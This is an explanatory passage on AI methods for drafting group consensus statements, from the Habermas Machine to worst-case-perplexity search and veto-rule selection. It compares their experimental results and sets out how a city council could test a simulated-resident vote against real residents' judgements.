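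*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but questions the machine's purpose, arguing that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. On this view, a group gains something from working out a statement together that it wouldn't gain from being given a good one. The objection applies more strongly to the council's procedure than to the Habermas Machine, whose participants at least wrote opinions, criticised drafts and voted.

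### Writing for the least satisfied member

A program can also use the simulated stakeholders while it writes instead of afterwards. Blair and Larson illustrate this with two people, one who favours solar energy and one who favours nuclear. A language model prompted with each person's opinion gives a probability to every possible continuation of "We should". Both probabilities are 0.7 for "invest in clean energy" and 0.1 for "wait and see". For "go nuclear", they are 0.2 for the solar supporter and 0.6 for the nuclear supporter. If the program continues "invest in clean energy" with "with a diverse portfolio", the probabilities of the whole statement are 0.56 and 0.63, in the same order. Continuing with "prioritizing solar" gives 0.49 and 0.14. The program judges each statement by the lower of its two probabilities, so it chooses the diverse portfolio.

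A statement has too many possible continuations to check them all. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial statements, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the best. Finite lookahead tries every short continuation from a limited choice of tokens, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats. In both methods, the best text is the one with the highest score for the least satisfied member. A final step tidies the wording.

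Blair and Larson compared methods by worst-case perplexity, which is the highest perplexity of any member of the group, so lower is better. A member's perplexity is e^(−s), where s is the likelihood score described earlier, the average log probability of the statement's tokens given that member's opinion. A worst-case perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in four under the least satisfied member's model.

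On three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.87 and lookahead 4.18. Choosing the best of four complete samples gave 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting an ordinary model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

The design of this test favours the search methods. The same Llama model wrote the new statements, supplied the scores that guided the search, and graded the results. Best-of-four also selected by the grading score, but from only four texts. The Habermas Machine was not designed to minimise perplexity, and its original statements came from a different language model, which by itself makes their wording less probable under Llama.

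A larger experiment in the paper's appendix used more graders. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, wrote statements on five issues. Gemma and Llama each calculated the worst-case perplexity. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each member. The last column gives the worst rank from any member, averaged over the runs.

| Method | Perplexity by Gemma | Perplexity by Llama | Worst rank by GPT-4.1 |
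|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Choosing the best of 50 complete statements did better than beam search on all three measures. Beam search beat the best of five and the best of ten when Gemma graded its own writing, but lost to both when Llama was the grader. One would expect this if the search partly exploited quirks of the model that guided it. Widening the search to keep eight partial statements instead of four did not help, and Gemma's perplexity rose from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson think this probably happens because the program discards partial statements too early to judge how they will turn out.

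The same appendix also reports a test of whether more candidates help. As the number rose from one to 20, best-of-N's perplexity fell from 18.59 to 6.92, and with 50 it was 7.43. The prompted Habermas Machine scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. Its simulated vote may be selecting badly, or for something that perplexity doesn't measure. Only human ratings could settle which, and nobody rated these statements. Blair and Larson recommend treating the output of their methods as material for discussion, not as a binding decision, until researchers understand the methods better.

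### Compromises that nobody voted on

The simplest way to compose an answer is to ask a model for a compromise. Chooi and colleagues tested this with different amounts of information and compared the results with using their veto rule to choose from 20 existing statements. The table gives average critical epsilon, where lower is better. The last column averages the five topics other than abortion.

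| Method | Abortion, mixed voters | Abortion, conservative voters | Other topics, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, choosing from 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0320 |
| Model shown the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0274 |
| Model shown the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0192 |
| Model shown 20 voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0049 |
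| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 | 0.0551 |

For the mixed population, the written compromises on abortion came close to the veto rule and were far better than a random statement. For conservative voters, the model wrote a statement worse than a random one, even after reading 20 statements from conservative viewpoints and seeing how 20 voters ranked them. Chooi and colleagues had predicted trouble with one-sided electorates because companies train language models to suit the general population. Personas helped most, and with them the compromises did well on the other five topics but still not on abortion.

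The comparison favors the veto rule in two ways. It measures critical epsilon, which the rule is designed to keep low, and the rule chose from statements that came from the voters' own viewpoints. Drafts from one neutral prompt would be much like the text the model wrote when it knew only the topic, so the quality of the candidate statements may explain as much of the result as the difference between choosing a statement and composing one.

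A program also inserted the new statements into the voters' finished rankings, which could have introduced errors. To check for this, the researchers inserted random statements in the same way. On abortion with mixed voters, the inserted random statements averaged 0.0700, close to the 0.0609 for random statements already in the rankings, so the insertion probably doesn't explain the large gaps. All the voters were simulated, as in the paper's other experiments on these topics.

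The council could use both approaches by adding a composed text to the slate as a seventeenth draft before the final ballots, so that the simulated residents can still reject it.

### A test the council could run

None of these experiments can tell the council whether its own vote works, because its residents, requests and simulated voters are different. It can find out with past requests that it did not use to design the procedure. Before the test it should fix the prompts, the number of drafts, the electorate and the voting rule. For each request it then compares the vote's winner with four other texts:

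| Alternative text | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The model's first draft | Whether choosing helps at all |
| The best of the same 16 drafts according to one general reward model | Whether many voters do better than one score |
| The winner when simulated residents of another city vote on the drafts | Whether the votes reflect this city's residents |
| A compromise written by a model that has read the residents' descriptions | Whether choosing does better than composing |

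The third comparison works like a placebo. Voters from a similar city might agree with the council's residents on many requests, so the comparison is most informative on issues where the two cities are known to differ.

The judges should include residents who supplied no data for the simulated voters, since a reward model may work well only for the people it was fitted to. A separate group of residents who were simulated should also judge, to show whether their models represent them. Every judge should see the texts in random order without knowing where they came from, and should rate agreement and quality separately. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice to measure their consistency, and the council could do this with a sample of its texts.

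The number of judgements the council needs depends on how large an effect it wants to detect. If residents prefer the vote's winner to the first draft in 60 per cent of comparisons, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically clear result. If the true figure is 53 per cent, roughly equivalent to a log-odds difference of 0.12 in a head-to-head choice, the council needs about 2,200. Many judgements of a single pair of drafts would provide little information about other requests, so the council should spread the judgements over as many requests as possible.

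An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose permit holders prefer the vote's winner in only 35 per cent of comparisons, while everyone else prefers it in 61 per cent. Because permit holders are only 4 per cent of the city, the overall figure is still 60 per cent. If 200 judgements were sampled in proportion to the population, only about eight would come from permit holders, too few to show the problem reliably. The council should therefore recruit extra permit holders, then weight each group by its population share when calculating the overall figure.

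For some requests, residents should also rank the whole slate, so the council can count real and simulated ballots under the same rule. Suppose a separate group of residents rates the average draft 5.0, the simulated winner 5.8 and the winner of the real ballots 6.6. The simulated vote has then achieved half the gain of a real vote. The ratings should come from people whose ballots were not counted, because voters who chose a draft will tend to rate it highly.

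Finally, the council should repeat the vote with new drafts and new voters. It could write ten slates for one request, draw ten electorates, and hold a vote for every combination. With rankings, these 100 votes would cost about $33 at the prices assumed earlier. Comparing the results across slates and across electorates shows which influences the winning position more.

Each kind of failure leaves a different pattern in the results:

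| Result | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated residents love the winner, but real ones prefer the first draft | The voters misjudge the drafts they like best | Fewer drafts, better screening, or no vote |
| The winner beats the first draft but not the best draft by a single score | Having many voters adds little | Use the single score |
| Voters from another city choose equally popular drafts | The voters reward good writing or share the model's general taste | Collect better data about residents |
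| Residents prefer the composed text | The slate lacks compromises | Add composed drafts before the vote |
| The winning position changes with each new slate | There are too few drafts, or the contest is close | Specify the positions in the prompts |
| The winning position changes with each new electorate | There are too few voters, or the city is divided | Enlarge the electorate or let councillors decide |
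| Most residents gain but one group loses | Poor simulation of that group, the voting rule or the slate | Recount with the group's real ballots |

The last case needs the most care because its three causes call for different remedies. If replacing the permit holders' simulated ballots with real ones changes the winner to a draft they accept, the simulation was at fault. If the winner stays the same, the council can recount the corrected ballots under a rule with a stronger veto. If permit holders find none of the drafts acceptable, correcting the ballots or changing the rule won't help them, and the council needs to generate new drafts with the model.
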